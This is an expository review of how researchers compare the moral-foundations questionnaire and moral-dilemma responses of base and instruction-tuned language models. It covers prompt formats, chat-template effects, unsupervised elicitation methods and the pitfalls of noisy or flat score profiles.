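# Moral foundations and moral dilemma responses of base and instruction-tuned language models

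## Base models, tuned models and moral foundations theory

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first pretrain the network on a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training, which covers all later training, turns the base model into a tuned model, an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Developers often label tuned models "instruct" or "chat".

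Researchers give language models the moral questionnaires and dilemmas that psychologists use with people. When a base model and a tuned model answer differently, researchers want to know how much of the moral pattern came from the pretraining text and how much came from post-training. The best evidence comes from comparing a base model with a tuned model trained from it. Few studies make this comparison. Most test only tuned models, so they can't show what the tuning changed.

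### From continuing text to answering questions

In pretraining the network works through text one position at a time. At each position, training nudges the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Formally, it minimizes

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. The formula has no term for good or bad moral opinions. A bishop's sermon and an insult under a video count alike, token for token. Developers do filter the text, so a base model is no neutral sample of what people have written, but its training target is still just the next token.

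It is hard to get a base model to answer a moral question in a form that can be compared with a tuned model's answer. Given only the question "Is it wrong to read a partner's messages without asking?", a base model will continue whatever document the question seems to belong to. It might add four more questions, as in a magazine quiz, or write a forum post in which someone confesses to having looked and a stranger replies that the partner deserved it. A second run may produce the opposite verdict. A tuned model would more likely reply that reading the messages is usually a breach of trust, allow an exception where somebody is in danger, and suggest a conversation. These examples are invented but typical.

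Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is normally the first stage of post-training. Developers collect instructions with example answers written by people or other models, and train the network to imitate the answers. The loss is the one above, usually computed only on the answer tokens. SFT teaches the model to answer questions in an assistant's voice. It can also teach the model the moral emphasis of the example answers.

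Preference optimization usually follows SFT. Raters, or a model standing in for them, compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model $r$ to those choices, so that the probability of answer $a$ being preferred to answer $b$ is $\sigma(r(a) - r(b))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. They then train the language model to maximize its average reward minus a penalty for diverging from the SFT model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. If raters tend to favour replies that mention trust over blunter ones, thousands of such choices can push a model toward moral concerns that were never written down as rules.

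A developer's tuning recipe is the particular data, methods and order of stages it uses, so two models tuned from the same base model can differ because their recipes do. Many recipes end with further reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to a task, a grader or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Much of this training uses mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, and whether it changes moral answers is an open empirical question. The stages are not always distinct in practice, because RLHF is itself a kind of reinforcement learning and developers repeat, merge or drop stages.

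### Five foundations, or one

Most studies that give models moral questionnaires borrow their categories from moral foundations theory. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed it in 2004 to explain how moralities can vary so much between societies and still have recognizable themes. On their account people judge mostly by quick intuition and find reasons afterwards. The intuitions fall into a few families, which evolved in response to recurrent problems of social life:

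- care, about suffering and the protection of the vulnerable;
- fairness, about cheating, reciprocity and rights;
- loyalty, about standing by one's group;
- authority, about deference to legitimate superiors and to tradition;
- sanctity, also called purity, about bodily and spiritual contamination.

Care and fairness are the individualizing foundations because they protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity are the binding foundations because they hold groups together. The theory's proponents have never insisted that there are exactly five foundations, and some add liberty, a concern about domination, as a sixth.

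Atari, Haidt and colleagues made a larger revision in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), splitting fairness into equality (equal treatment and equal outcomes) and proportionality (rewards that match merit or contribution). Across the 19 national samples in their main study, the correlation between the two averaged 0.21, so they are not opposite ends of one scale. The correlation ranged from about zero in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates.

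Other psychologists reject the division of morality into separate foundations. Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray's theory of dyadic morality holds that moral judgments of every kind largely reduce to perceived harm between persons. On this view, people who condemn an apparently victimless act do so because they perceive a victim. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes the human evidence as graded, with studies often recovering several dimensions that correlate with one another. Multiple dimensions are difficult for a strict harm theory to explain, but the correlations leave room for a large shared component. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022) notes that critics have also attacked moral foundations theory's claim that the foundations are innate and called its choice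 of factors contrived.

The dispute over whether the moral foundations are distinct or all rest on harm affects how to interpret a model's scores. Suppose a tuned model rates cruelty as worse than its base model does, and disrespect as milder. If the foundations are distinct, tuning has reweighted separate concerns. But the same ratings could appear if harm underlies all the foundations, in which case tuning may only have sharpened a single distinction between what hurts people and what doesn't.

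### Three instruments

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), which Graham, Nosek and colleagues (2011) presented in *Mapping the Moral Domain*, has 30 scored items, six for each foundation. For half of them, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is to judging right and wrong, such as whether somebody suffered emotionally (a care item), from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). For the other half, they rate their agreement with a statement, also from 0 to 5. A foundation's score is the sum of its six ratings or, in many studies, their mean. Two further items are used to detect people who are not paying attention. In one, respondents rate whether being good at math is morally relevant. This check would be just as useful for detecting a model whose ratings do not depend on the content of the questions.

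The self-scorable *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008) gives average totals for politically moderate Americans. On the 0 to 5 scale, these are about 3.4 for care, 3.4 for fairness, 2.7 for loyalty, 2.8 for authority and 2.1 for purity.

Atari and colleagues wrote its successor, the MFQ-2, with new items and data from 25 populations. It has 36 items, six for each of six foundations (care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity). Respondents rate how well each item describes them, from 1 to 5, and the score is again a mean. One equality item is that the world would be better if everyone earned the same, and one proportionality item is that harder workers should end up with more money. Many items describe the respondent's feelings, such as being pained at seeing someone ignore another person's needs. It is unclear what a truthful rating of such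 an item would be for a language model. Researchers still use the questionnaire on models. For example, Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave it to four models in eight languages.

The Moral Foundations Vignettes, published in 2015, are 132 sentences that describe concrete acts rather than abstract principles. Each is 14 to 17 words long and describes something the reader witnesses. Each moral vignette is meant to violate one foundation and no other. In a fairness vignette, for example, a student copies a classmate's answers during an exam. Some vignettes break only a social convention and serve as controls. Respondents rate how wrong the act is on a five-step scale from "not at all wrong" to "extremely wrong". Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 116 vignettes to models and coded the steps 0 to 4, so a foundation's score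 is the average wrongness rating of the acts that violate it.

Scores from the MFQ, the MFQ-2 and the vignettes do not convert into one another. A 3 is above the midpoint of the MFQ's scale but exactly at the midpoint of the MFQ-2's. The MFQ and the vignettes also define fairness differently. The MFQ mixes equal treatment with rights and justice, while the fairness vignettes are nearly all about cheating and free riding, which is closer to proportionality. A model could therefore score high on fairness in one and middling in the other without being inconsistent.

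### What people's scores look like

The best-known finding in humans is that moral foundations differ with political orientation. In *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009), Graham, Haidt and Nosek reported four studies in which liberals endorsed care and fairness more than the other three foundations, and conservatives endorsed all five more equally. Using the MFQ-2, Atari and colleagues found the expected pattern for care, loyalty, authority and purity across 19 nations. They also found that, of the two parts of fairness, equality is associated with the political left and proportionality with the right.

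The size of the political gap depends heavily on the instrument. Blumenau and Lauderdale (2023), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, showed about 2,400 Americans and 1,600 Britons pairs of vignettes and asked which act was worse. They analysed the choices with a paired-comparison model from the same family as those underlying reward models in RLHF. Severity estimates for the left and the right correlated at 0.91 in the United States and 0.94 in Britain. In a similar comparison of MFQ items with another American sample, the correlation was only 0.37. Respondents ranked sanctity below care and fairness as an abstract principle but judged concrete violations of it about as harshly as violations of the other two. The foundation an act violated explained only 31 to 38 percent of the variation in severity between vignettes, so the choice of vignettes also matters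 a good deal. If people's moral ordering changes this much between principles and cases, a change that tuning produces on one instrument need not appear on another.

Cultural differences are also large, and uneven across foundations. These are mean MFQ-2 scores for five of the 19 nations that Atari and colleagues sampled, with roughly 200 people in each:

| Nation | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
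|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 4.38 | 3.56 | 4.37 | 4.42 | 4.18 | 4.19 |
| Nigeria | 4.32 | 2.90 | 4.14 | 4.11 | 4.21 | 3.80 |
| France | 4.08 | 3.23 | 4.12 | 3.86 | 3.88 | 3.09 |
| Ireland | 4.01 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 3.29 | 3.49 | 2.51 |
| Japan | 3.03 | 2.27 | 3.14 | 2.66 | 2.67 | 2.63 |

Japan scores low on almost every foundation, which could reflect how Japanese respondents use rating scales as much as what they value. Across the other 18 nations, national means span 0.76 points for care and 1.68 for purity. Purity scores also rise most steeply with a nation's cultural distance from the United States. However, only purity failed the study's test of comparability between countries, so its national means call for some caution.

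Researchers disagree about whether the older MFQ can support such comparisons. One analysis of its short form across 27 countries concluded that it cannot. In *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* (2019), Doğruyol and colleagues used the short form in 30 societies and concluded that it can. Atari and colleagues object that this second result depends on grouping societies into just two blocs, Western and non-Western.

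The grouping of foundations into individualizing and binding seems to hold only in some populations. It appears clearly in American MFQ data from more than 260,000 people. With the MFQ-2, the six foundations formed a single cluster in 16 of the 19 nations, and care and equality separated from the rest only in Ireland and New Zealand. In an American MFQ-2 sample, proportionality grouped with the binding foundations. The two groups are a convenient shorthand for summarizing a model's scores, but it would be a mistake to expect every population or model to divide this way.

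### Moral profiles and what they measure

A model's moral profile is its set of scores on one instrument. On the MFQ, the profile is five numbers, like those given above for the moderate American. The measured effect of tuning in a matched pair is the tuned model's score minus the base model's score on each foundation.

An average score can hide how a model distributes probability across answers. Where the provider exposed the probabilities, Kirgis scored each vignette as a weighted average over the three most likely answers, $\sum_k s_k p_k$, in which $s_k$ is a rating and $p_k$ is the probability the model gave it. A model that puts all its probability on 2 ("somewhat wrong") gets the same score as one that splits its probability evenly between 0 and 4 and so has no settled verdict. Tuning could change which answer a model gives without changing how much probability it assigns to it, or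 the reverse. A single run of a questionnaire also doesn't measure whether a model's answers are stable. A model might condemn an act with near certainty, then approve of it with equal certainty when the options are reversed or the question is reworded.

A profile also does not by itself show that a model holds values. Yu and colleagues point out that answers alone cannot distinguish a model with an organized moral framework from one engaged in "moral mimicry", which reproduces the moral phrasing of its training text with nothing stable behind it. The MFQ items have been public since 2008, so a model's training text may well include them, along with typical answers. In people, Atari and colleagues report, MFQ care scores correlate with empathy and generosity, and purity scores with religious attendance, which is some reason to think the ratings reflect more than how people fill in forms.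 Similar support for a model's ratings would have to come from its behaviour in other tasks or from measurements inside the network. Kirgis calls assigning values to language models a fraught task but measures their answers anyway, on the ground that people will deal with models as if they were moral agents.

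## How a base model and a tuned model can be asked the same moral question

A questionnaire item that works on a tuned model can fail completely on its base model, and the reverse also happens. The tuned model has been trained on a chat template, the fixed markers that separate a user's turn from the assistant's, but the base model has not. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that chat-formatted prompts made Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small base model from Alibaba, produce gibberish. The model gave readable output only when the prompt was plain text opening with "Answer the following question."

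Some base models are much easier to question than others. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested whether pretrained models answer a question directly instead of continuing or expanding it, and found that every Qwen2.5 base model already worked as a chat model without a template. The paper hypothesizes that Alibaba pretrained the mathematical versions on questions joined to their answers. If so, Alibaba did in pretraining some of what other developers do in post-training. A small difference between the moral responses of a Qwen2.5 base model and its tuned version would then be weak evidence that tuning changes little.

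Tuned models sometimes decline to choose. In *DailyDilemmas*, Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024) used GPT-4 to help write 1,360 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions, and put them to six tuned models. Mixtral-8x7B tended to reply that the choice was challenging. It answered only 74.85 percent of the dilemmas even after the researchers added an instruction to pick one action. The unanswered dilemmas may not be a random sample. Mixtral's results were neutral on purity, and the researchers suspect that it often left the purity dilemmas unanswered.

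### Getting an answer out

The most natural method is to let the model write a reply and then classify it. In *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), which tests whether open models act on their own moral judgments, a tuned model answered each scenario 32 times with some sampling randomness. A program matched each reply to an option and left refusals and hedges unclassified. It classified 99.97 percent of 10,240 replies, but the model was tuned and had been told to reply with a single letter. A base model given the same prompt may write a page of further questions instead of an answer.

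So for base models researchers usually build a document in which an answer is the obvious next token. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, describe the standard version. The prompt has the word "Question:", the question, the options on lines labelled A, B and so on, and finally "Answer:". The model writes nothing. Researchers read the probability it gives to each option letter as the next token, and rescale these so that they sum to one:

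$$\hat p(k) = \frac{p(\ell_k)}{\sum_j p(\ell_j)},$$

where $\ell_k$ is the letter of option $k$. Yu and colleagues do the same with the digits 1 to 5 to score MFQ-2 items on base and tuned models.

Rescaling can make a model appear to favor one option when it gave almost no probability to either. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.003 and B 0.001, with nearly all the rest going to a line break. The rescaled probability of A is 75 percent, which looks like a fairly firm view but rests on 0.4 percent of the model's probability. To avoid this, Reblitz-Richardson discards a scenario unless the option letters together hold at least half of the probability. In one comparison, both versions of OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, read the scenarios as plain text, without the tuned model's template. The base version met the threshold on 359 of 397 scenarios, and the tuned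 version on only 242. The threshold also limits the comparison to the scenarios on which both models pass, here 225, and these may not be typical of the rest.

Even a tuned model that meets the minimum threshold may write an answer other than the letter it gives the highest probability. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-letter probabilities heavily misrepresent tuned models' written answers, and it raised particular doubts about sensitive topics where refusal is likely. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that tuned models' written answers were also more robust than first-letter probabilities when the researchers altered the questions. This complicates a matched comparison, because the method that works best for a base model, reading letter probabilities, is a poor guide to what a tuned model tells its users.

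Researchers can also put a few worked examples in the prompt, which is called few-shot prompting. The examples show a base model that the document consists of questions and short answers. In a moral task, the examples also include verdicts, and a base model may continue the moral pattern along with the format. One way to check for this is to include a baseline prompt whose example labels are random, as *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) does. Such examples convey the format but nothing systematic about which answer is right.

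The order of the options can also affect a model's answer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked 43 models, base and tuned, 25 questions from a US census survey. They define a model's A-bias as the probability that it picks the label "A", averaged over the possible orderings of the answers, minus $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of options. An unbiased model scores zero. All the models had a substantial A-bias, especially the smaller ones, and tuning did not reduce it. GPT-2, an early base model, would seem to represent a population with too many men when the two answers to the question about sex are in their standard order, and one with too many women when the order is reversed.

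Averaging over orderings removes the bias. In this study, the base models' adjusted answers were close to uniform whatever the question, while those of tuned models varied more from question to question. A comparison without this adjustment could therefore mistake a base model's bias toward the letter A for a moral position. But near-uniform answers to census questions are not enough to conclude that a base model has no moral position. Census questions ask about a respondent whom the prompt never describes, so the model has little information on which to base an answer. A vignette about a student copying in an exam provides much more.

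Some researchers search for a prompt that suits the base model. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) tried 32 combinations of instruction, answer format and option symbol, and kept the one that gave the most balanced predictions. This rule is reasonable for an exam whose correct answers are spread evenly across the answer letters. With moral dilemmas, nobody knows in advance what balance to expect, and the rule could select the prompt that makes the model look most undecided.

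The number of items a model sees at once can also affect whether it gives usable answers. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) put each item in a fresh conversation because three Qwen models gave no usable answers when they received the items in a batch. Three of the six models in the study failed the questionnaire's attention check. The study reports the midpoint of each model's conflicting readings as its score, because nothing showed which reading was closer to the model's real profile, though the midpoint may be an answer the model never gave.

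### Thirty dilemmas and three pairs

Chiu and colleagues ran into most of these problems when a reviewer asked them to compare base and tuned versions of the open models in their study. They used 30 dilemmas and the base and tuned versions of Llama-2-70B, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. Their prompt for the tuned models asked for "Action 1" (to do the thing in question) or "Action 2" (not to do it). They could not use this prompt unchanged on the base models, so they tried at least 20 prompts on each. The best one gave four worked examples inside chat-style markers. In one example, a park ranger finds campers in a restricted area, and the sample answer is to approach them.

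The Llama-2-70B base model answered "Action 1" to all 30 dilemmas. The Mixtral base model repeated the prompt instead of choosing either action. Only the Llama-3-70B base model gave answers worth comparing.

Llama-2 most likely chose "Action 1" every time because of a preference for the label, rather than for action over inaction. "Action 1" always meant acting, so distinguishing the two explanations would have required swapping the labels on half the dilemmas.

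The base and tuned versions of Llama-3-70B differed most clearly in emotions. The researchers had assigned values to each action in advance and mapped those values to a psychologist's list of emotions, among other things. The tuned model chose actions linked to joy, anticipation and optimism more often than the base model did, and actions linked to sadness less often. The two models showed no large difference in virtues and differed little on cultural dimensions. The base model's preference for the World Values Survey's traditional values was 3.64 percent and the tuned model's was 0.08 percent, and their results on the survey's other three dimensions were similar.

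Chiu and colleagues suggest that human raters reward optimistic replies during RLHF, and that Western sources dominate both the pretraining and the post-training data. Both explanations are plausible, but one pair of models' responses to 30 dilemmas can't test them. The base model's prompt also included four examples that the tuned model's original prompt lacked, which may account for part of the emotional difference. With so few dilemmas, the comparison could easily have missed a modest shift in cultural values.

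The researchers think Llama-3-70B could do the task because Meta pretrained it on far more text (15 trillion tokens, against 2 trillion for Llama-2) or on text resembling the task. If so, the base models that give usable answers are the ones that already resemble assistants, and comparing only those models will tend to understate the effect of post-training on the others.

### A template that changes the sign

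One response is to give both models the same plain text. Reblitz-Richardson tested this and found that it was not a safe method on some models.

The study presents each scenario to a model in two versions. The first casts the model as the person who must act, as in "You are Dana", a hospital administrator who could enter a false waiting time and secure a bonus. The second asks the model what Dana should do. The gap is the probability of the rule-breaking option in the first version minus its probability in the second, so a positive gap means the model is more likely to choose that option when it is cast as the person acting. Each scenario also has a matching version without the incentive, which is used for the format check.

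With plain-text prompts, the tuned OLMo-3-7B had a gap of −0.038 (95 percent interval −0.059 to −0.015), meaning it looked more cautious as an actor than as a judge. With prompts in its own chat template, the gap was +0.055 (0.034 to 0.076). These two figures come from different subsets of the scenarios, but that does not explain the change in sign, because an earlier checkpoint of the same model, taken after supervised fine-tuning, showed the same change when both formats used the same 310 scenarios. Its gap was −0.019 in plain text and +0.033 in the template.

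The sign also reversed for Tulu 3, which Ai2 tuned from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B base model using its own recipe. It did not reverse for Meta's own tuned version, where dropping the template moved the gap by −0.002, with an interval that includes zero. Since the two models share a base, the distortion must come from something in the tuning recipes. A researcher can't know beforehand whether using plain text will distort a given tuned model's results.

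The trouble this makes for a matched comparison is easiest to see in symbols. Let $m(T,\text{chat})$ be the measurement on the tuned model in its template, $m(B,\text{text})$ the measurement on the base model in plain text, and so on. Then

$$m(T,\text{chat}) - m(B,\text{text}) = \underbrace{m(T,\text{text}) - m(B,\text{text})}_{\text{tuning, in plain text}} + \underbrace{m(T,\text{chat}) - m(T,\text{text})}_{\text{format}}.$$

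For OLMo-3 with nothing at stake, the base model's gap in plain text was 0.024. Using plain text for both models gives a tuning effect of −0.038 − 0.024 = −0.062, so tuning seems to make the model more cautious when it acts. Using each model's own format gives 0.055 − 0.024 = +0.031, so tuning seems to make it less cautious. The difference of 0.093 between these results comes entirely from the format used for the tuned model, though the arithmetic is again rough because the subsets of scenarios differ. Using plain text for both models mismeasures the tuned one, while using two formats mixes the effect of tuning with the effect of the format. Reblitz-Richardson reports the base figure only as a description and doesn't use it to make a before-and-after claim.

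Researchers have handled this in different ways, mostly in studies outside ethics. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) gives base models a statement to complete and tuned models a direct question, in their own template where they have one. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tests whether 41 open models track a character's mistaken belief. It deliberately uses the same prompt for all of them, then retests the 21 tuned models in their own templates in case the shared prompt put them at a disadvantage.

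*LLM DNA* (2025) argues for dropping the chat template. It detects which models are related to one another, and its accuracy rose by 1 to 3 percent when tuned models received plain text. But a format can raise that accuracy by making a tuned model look like its base, so researchers studying what tuning changed should be wary of such a format.

The missing measurement is $m(B,\text{chat})$, the base model tested in the chat template. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this would only measure gibberish. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) made the measurement with Qwen2.5, scoring how well base and tuned models agree with a reference ordering. The tuned model agreed better at every size, both in plain text and in the template. The size of its advantage was much less stable, and on the study's margin score two of the tuned models scored far higher in the template than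 in plain text. So a change of format can alter the size of an effect without changing its direction. Qwen2.5 is a favourable case, though, because its base models already behave much like chat models.

Reblitz-Richardson avoids the problem by comparing only the checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning, all under one template. This isolates the effects of DPO and reinforcement learning, but it leaves out the base model, so it can't measure what supervised fine-tuning did.

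### Missing knowledge or failed elicitation

When a base model scores badly on a moral test, it may lack the moral knowledge, or the prompt may have failed to bring that knowledge out. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tried to distinguish these explanations by having base models produce moral labels without showing them any human moral judgments.

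They used internal coherence maximization (ICM), an algorithm that *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced. It takes a set of claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", and looks for the assignment of "true" and "false" that the base model finds most predictable as a whole. The score to maximize is

$$\sum_i \log p\big(y_i \mid x_i, \{(x_j, y_j)\}_{j \neq i}\big) - \text{penalty for contradictions},$$

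where $x_i$ is a claim and $y_i$ its provisional label. Each label earns credit for being what the model would predict after reading all the other labelled claims. The algorithm starts from a few random labels, proposes new ones or revises old ones, repairs contradictions, and keeps a change if the score rises. Now and then it keeps a change that lowers the score, so as not to get stuck.

The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B and 70B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and OLMo2-13B. They compared ICM with asking each base model directly, using a prompt optimized to make it behave like an assistant, and with asking the chat versions directly.

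The Commonsense Norm Bank is a collection of crowdsourced moral judgments. When asked directly about 2,024 of its claims, the smallest Llama base model did little better than chance, and the 70B model reached about 75 percent accuracy. The chat versions scored roughly 8 percentage points higher than their base models. For all four base models, ICM labels agreed with the human judgments at least 81 percent of the time, more often than the chat versions did. Giving the chat versions many human-labelled examples helped them only slightly.

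The second test took 1,024 items from each of four parts of ETHICS, a benchmark whose writers kept only cases on which annotators largely agreed. Accuracy of the base models, asked directly and then with ICM, was about as follows (in percent):

| Base model | Part of ETHICS | Asked directly | With ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Commonsense morality | 65 | 86 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Commonsense morality | 67 | 96 |
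| Llama-3.1-8B | Deontology and justice | 58 | 80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Utilitarianism | 52 | 60 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Utilitarianism | 76 | 82 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Utilitarianism | 49 | 60 |

A third test had 8,094 statements that ascribe human rights to particular groups. The base models erred on 11.97 percent of them, the chat versions on 9.85 percent and ICM on 4.1 percent. This result is harder to interpret as a moral one because a statement like "Women have the right to equal pay" can be a claim about morality or about the law in a particular place. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", errors fell for all models.

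On everyday morality, Mistral's base model scored 67 percent when asked directly and 96 percent with ICM, which used no outside moral labels. This is strong evidence that the lower score mostly reflected how the model was asked rather than a lack of moral knowledge. The results are less clear for the utilitarian items, which ask which of two experiences is more pleasant. The score rose from 49 to 60 percent, which could be because the model doesn't know the answers or because the method doesn't suit the task.

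ICM labels a whole set of claims together and lets each label inform the others, while the chat versions answered without any such search. The researchers did not run ICM on the chat versions, so the comparison mixes a difference between models with a difference between methods. It therefore doesn't establish that chat tuning damages moral judgment.

The labels ICM finds may also track something other than morality. Its inventors built a task meant for ICM to fail, in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing. Canavan and colleagues found a failure that is harder to notice in the Llama-3.1-8B base model. They asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, and nearly every method they tried sorted the statements by political leaning instead. They did not test ICM, but one of their methods repeatedly feeds a model's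 own labels back to it as examples. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method is about as accurate as ICM and needs much less compute. A search for coherent moral labels could similarly settle on whether a claim sounds polite, which would often give the right answer on a benchmark of clear cases.

These methods do worse on contested questions. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to arithmetic problems with political value claims, hoping for confident scores on the arithmetic and middling ones on the politics. With the Llama-3.1-70B base model, every method that used no human labels for the task was about as confident on the politics as on the arithmetic. A method that rewards coherence can push a divided model toward one side, so it is a poor way to find out whether the base model was divided.

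A good score under some method shows that a model has the knowledge, but bad scores under every method tried so far are much weaker evidence that it doesn't, unless there is evidence that the method would have detected the knowledge. Reblitz-Richardson tested this for tuned models by instructing each to take the rule-breaking option, which moved the measured probability by 0.50 to 0.62. No base model was checked this way. The incentive had zero measured effect on the gap in the Llama-3.1-8B base model, but the method may have failed to detect an effect, and Reblitz-Richardson does not conclude that there was none.

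### What a matched comparison should report

- The exact checkpoints, and whether both come from the same pretrained weights.
- The full prompt each model received, with its template, worked examples and system prompt. OLMo-3's template inserts a system prompt of its own when the researcher gives none.
- The tuned model's results with and without its template, and the base model's in both formats if it can read the template.
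- The share of items each model answered, the probability on the options before rescaling, and the result on the items both models answered.
- Results for each option order as well as their average.
- Each model's score on items with an obvious answer, in the same format as the dilemmas.

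## Emphasis on care and fairness in questionnaire and vignette scores

After dealing with the format problems, a researcher has five MFQ scores for a base model and five for the model tuned from it. The claim that tuning increased the emphasis on care and fairness could mean that the care and fairness scores went up, or that they went up relative to loyalty, authority and sanctity. In some of the data below, the claim is true in one sense and false in the other.

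### Raw and relative emphasis

The raw emphasis on a foundation is simply its score. The relative emphasis on care and fairness is the mean of those two scores minus the mean of the other three:

$$E = \frac{C + F}{2} - \frac{L + A + S}{3}.$$

For the politically moderate Americans whose MFQ averages appeared earlier, $E$ is about 0.87. A respondent who rates all five foundations equally has an $E$ of zero, however high or low the ratings are.

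Here is an invented example, in which a developer tunes one base model with two different recipes:

| Invented scores (0 to 5) | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 0.45 |
| Tuned with recipe 1 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.45 |
| Tuned with recipe 2 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.2 | −0.15 |

Both recipes raise every raw score, including the care score. But recipe 1 more than triples the relative emphasis, while recipe 2 makes it slightly negative.

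A general tendency to give high ratings does not affect relative emphasis if it raises every score equally, for example by half a point. This stops being true near the top of the scale. A model that already scores 4.8 on care can gain only 0.2 points, so a stronger tendency to agree raises its other scores more and makes it appear less focused on care.

### Random answers look like balanced values

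A model that picks each rating from 0 to 5 with equal probability averages

$$\frac{0+1+2+3+4+5}{6} = 2.5$$

on every foundation, and its $E$ averages zero. A model that considered every item and found all five foundations moderately important would get the same scores. A flat profile from a base model is therefore ambiguous, and the five numbers alone can't resolve it.

Random answers can also produce uneven scores. In a single run of the 30 items, chance alone gives $E$ a standard deviation of about 0.64, so roughly one random run in twelve would show at least as much relative emphasis on care and fairness as the moderate American. Averaging many runs removes this noise, but taking a majority vote on each item may not, because when six ratings are about equally common, the winning rating is close to random.

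Many base models probably give some answers that depend on the item and others that are close to random. Let $\lambda$ be the share of answers that depend on the item, and suppose it is the same for every foundation. A foundation with a noise-free score of $s$ then averages $\lambda s + (1-\lambda)\,2.5$, and the relative emphasis shrinks from $E$ to $\lambda E$.

This can make tuning appear to change a model's moral emphasis when it has not. Suppose a base model and a tuned model have the same underlying profile, that of the moderate American, but $\lambda$ is 0.3 for the base model and 0.95 for the tuned one. Measured care rises from 2.77 to 3.36, measured purity falls from 2.38 to 2.12, and $E$ rises from 0.26 to 0.82. Tuning has only made the answers less random, but it appears to have taught the model to value care over purity. Noise reduction alone multiplies every score's distance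 from 2.5 by the same factor, here about 3.2, which a real change in emphasis would not normally do.

Even tuned models sometimes produce meaningless flat profiles. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* compares six tuned models with 1,282 Norwegians. The three models that failed its attention check scored near the human average on every foundation, and the paper warns against treating this as a sign that they are human-like. One of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, mostly answered "5" regardless of the item. The Norwegian questionnaire uses ratings from 1 to 6, so random answers would total 21 on average for each foundation. Norwegians average 21.6 for loyalty, 22.0 for authority and 20.0 for purity, so average scores on these three foundations can hardly distinguish their answers from random ones.

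Flat profiles can also be mistaken for conservative ones. American conservatives have flatter profiles than liberals, so anything that flattens a model's scores, whether noise or a tendency to agree with questionnaire items, moves its profile toward the conservative pattern.

### GPT-3 and PaLM

Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave the MFQ to several versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and to Google's PaLM. The prompt listed the possible ratings and included one example statement, such as "The sky is blue", with a rating. The researchers presented each item 50 times, varying the example's rating so that it would not bias the result, and took the most common answer.

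They then added up the absolute differences between an engine's five scores and the averages of nine human groups. The smaller engines, Babbage and Curie, were mostly further from people than the much larger DaVinci2. DaVinci3, which outsiders believed OpenAI had trained with RLHF, was further from its closest human group than DaVinci2 was, and the researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may move a model away from people. The full set of distances is less clear:

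| Human group | Distance from DaVinci2 | Distance from DaVinci3 |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous online liberals | 4.03 | 4.03 |
| Anonymous online moderates | 1.48 | 3.42 |
| Anonymous online conservatives | 1.23 | 2.77 |
| American liberals | 4.83 | 3.87 |
| American moderates | 2.98 | 2.62 |
| American conservatives | 2.57 | 2.90 |
| Korean liberals | 3.53 | 1.83 |
| Korean moderates | 2.88 | 1.82 |
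| Korean conservatives | 2.57 | 2.07 |

DaVinci3, which had extra training, is further than DaVinci2 from three of the human groups, closer to five and equally far from one.

This comparison can't isolate the effect of instruction tuning, because the engines differ in size as well as training. DaVinci2 was probably OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which had already undergone supervised fine-tuning, so the table most likely compares two tuned models. The researchers tested only an instruction-tuned PaLM and had no untuned version to compare it with.

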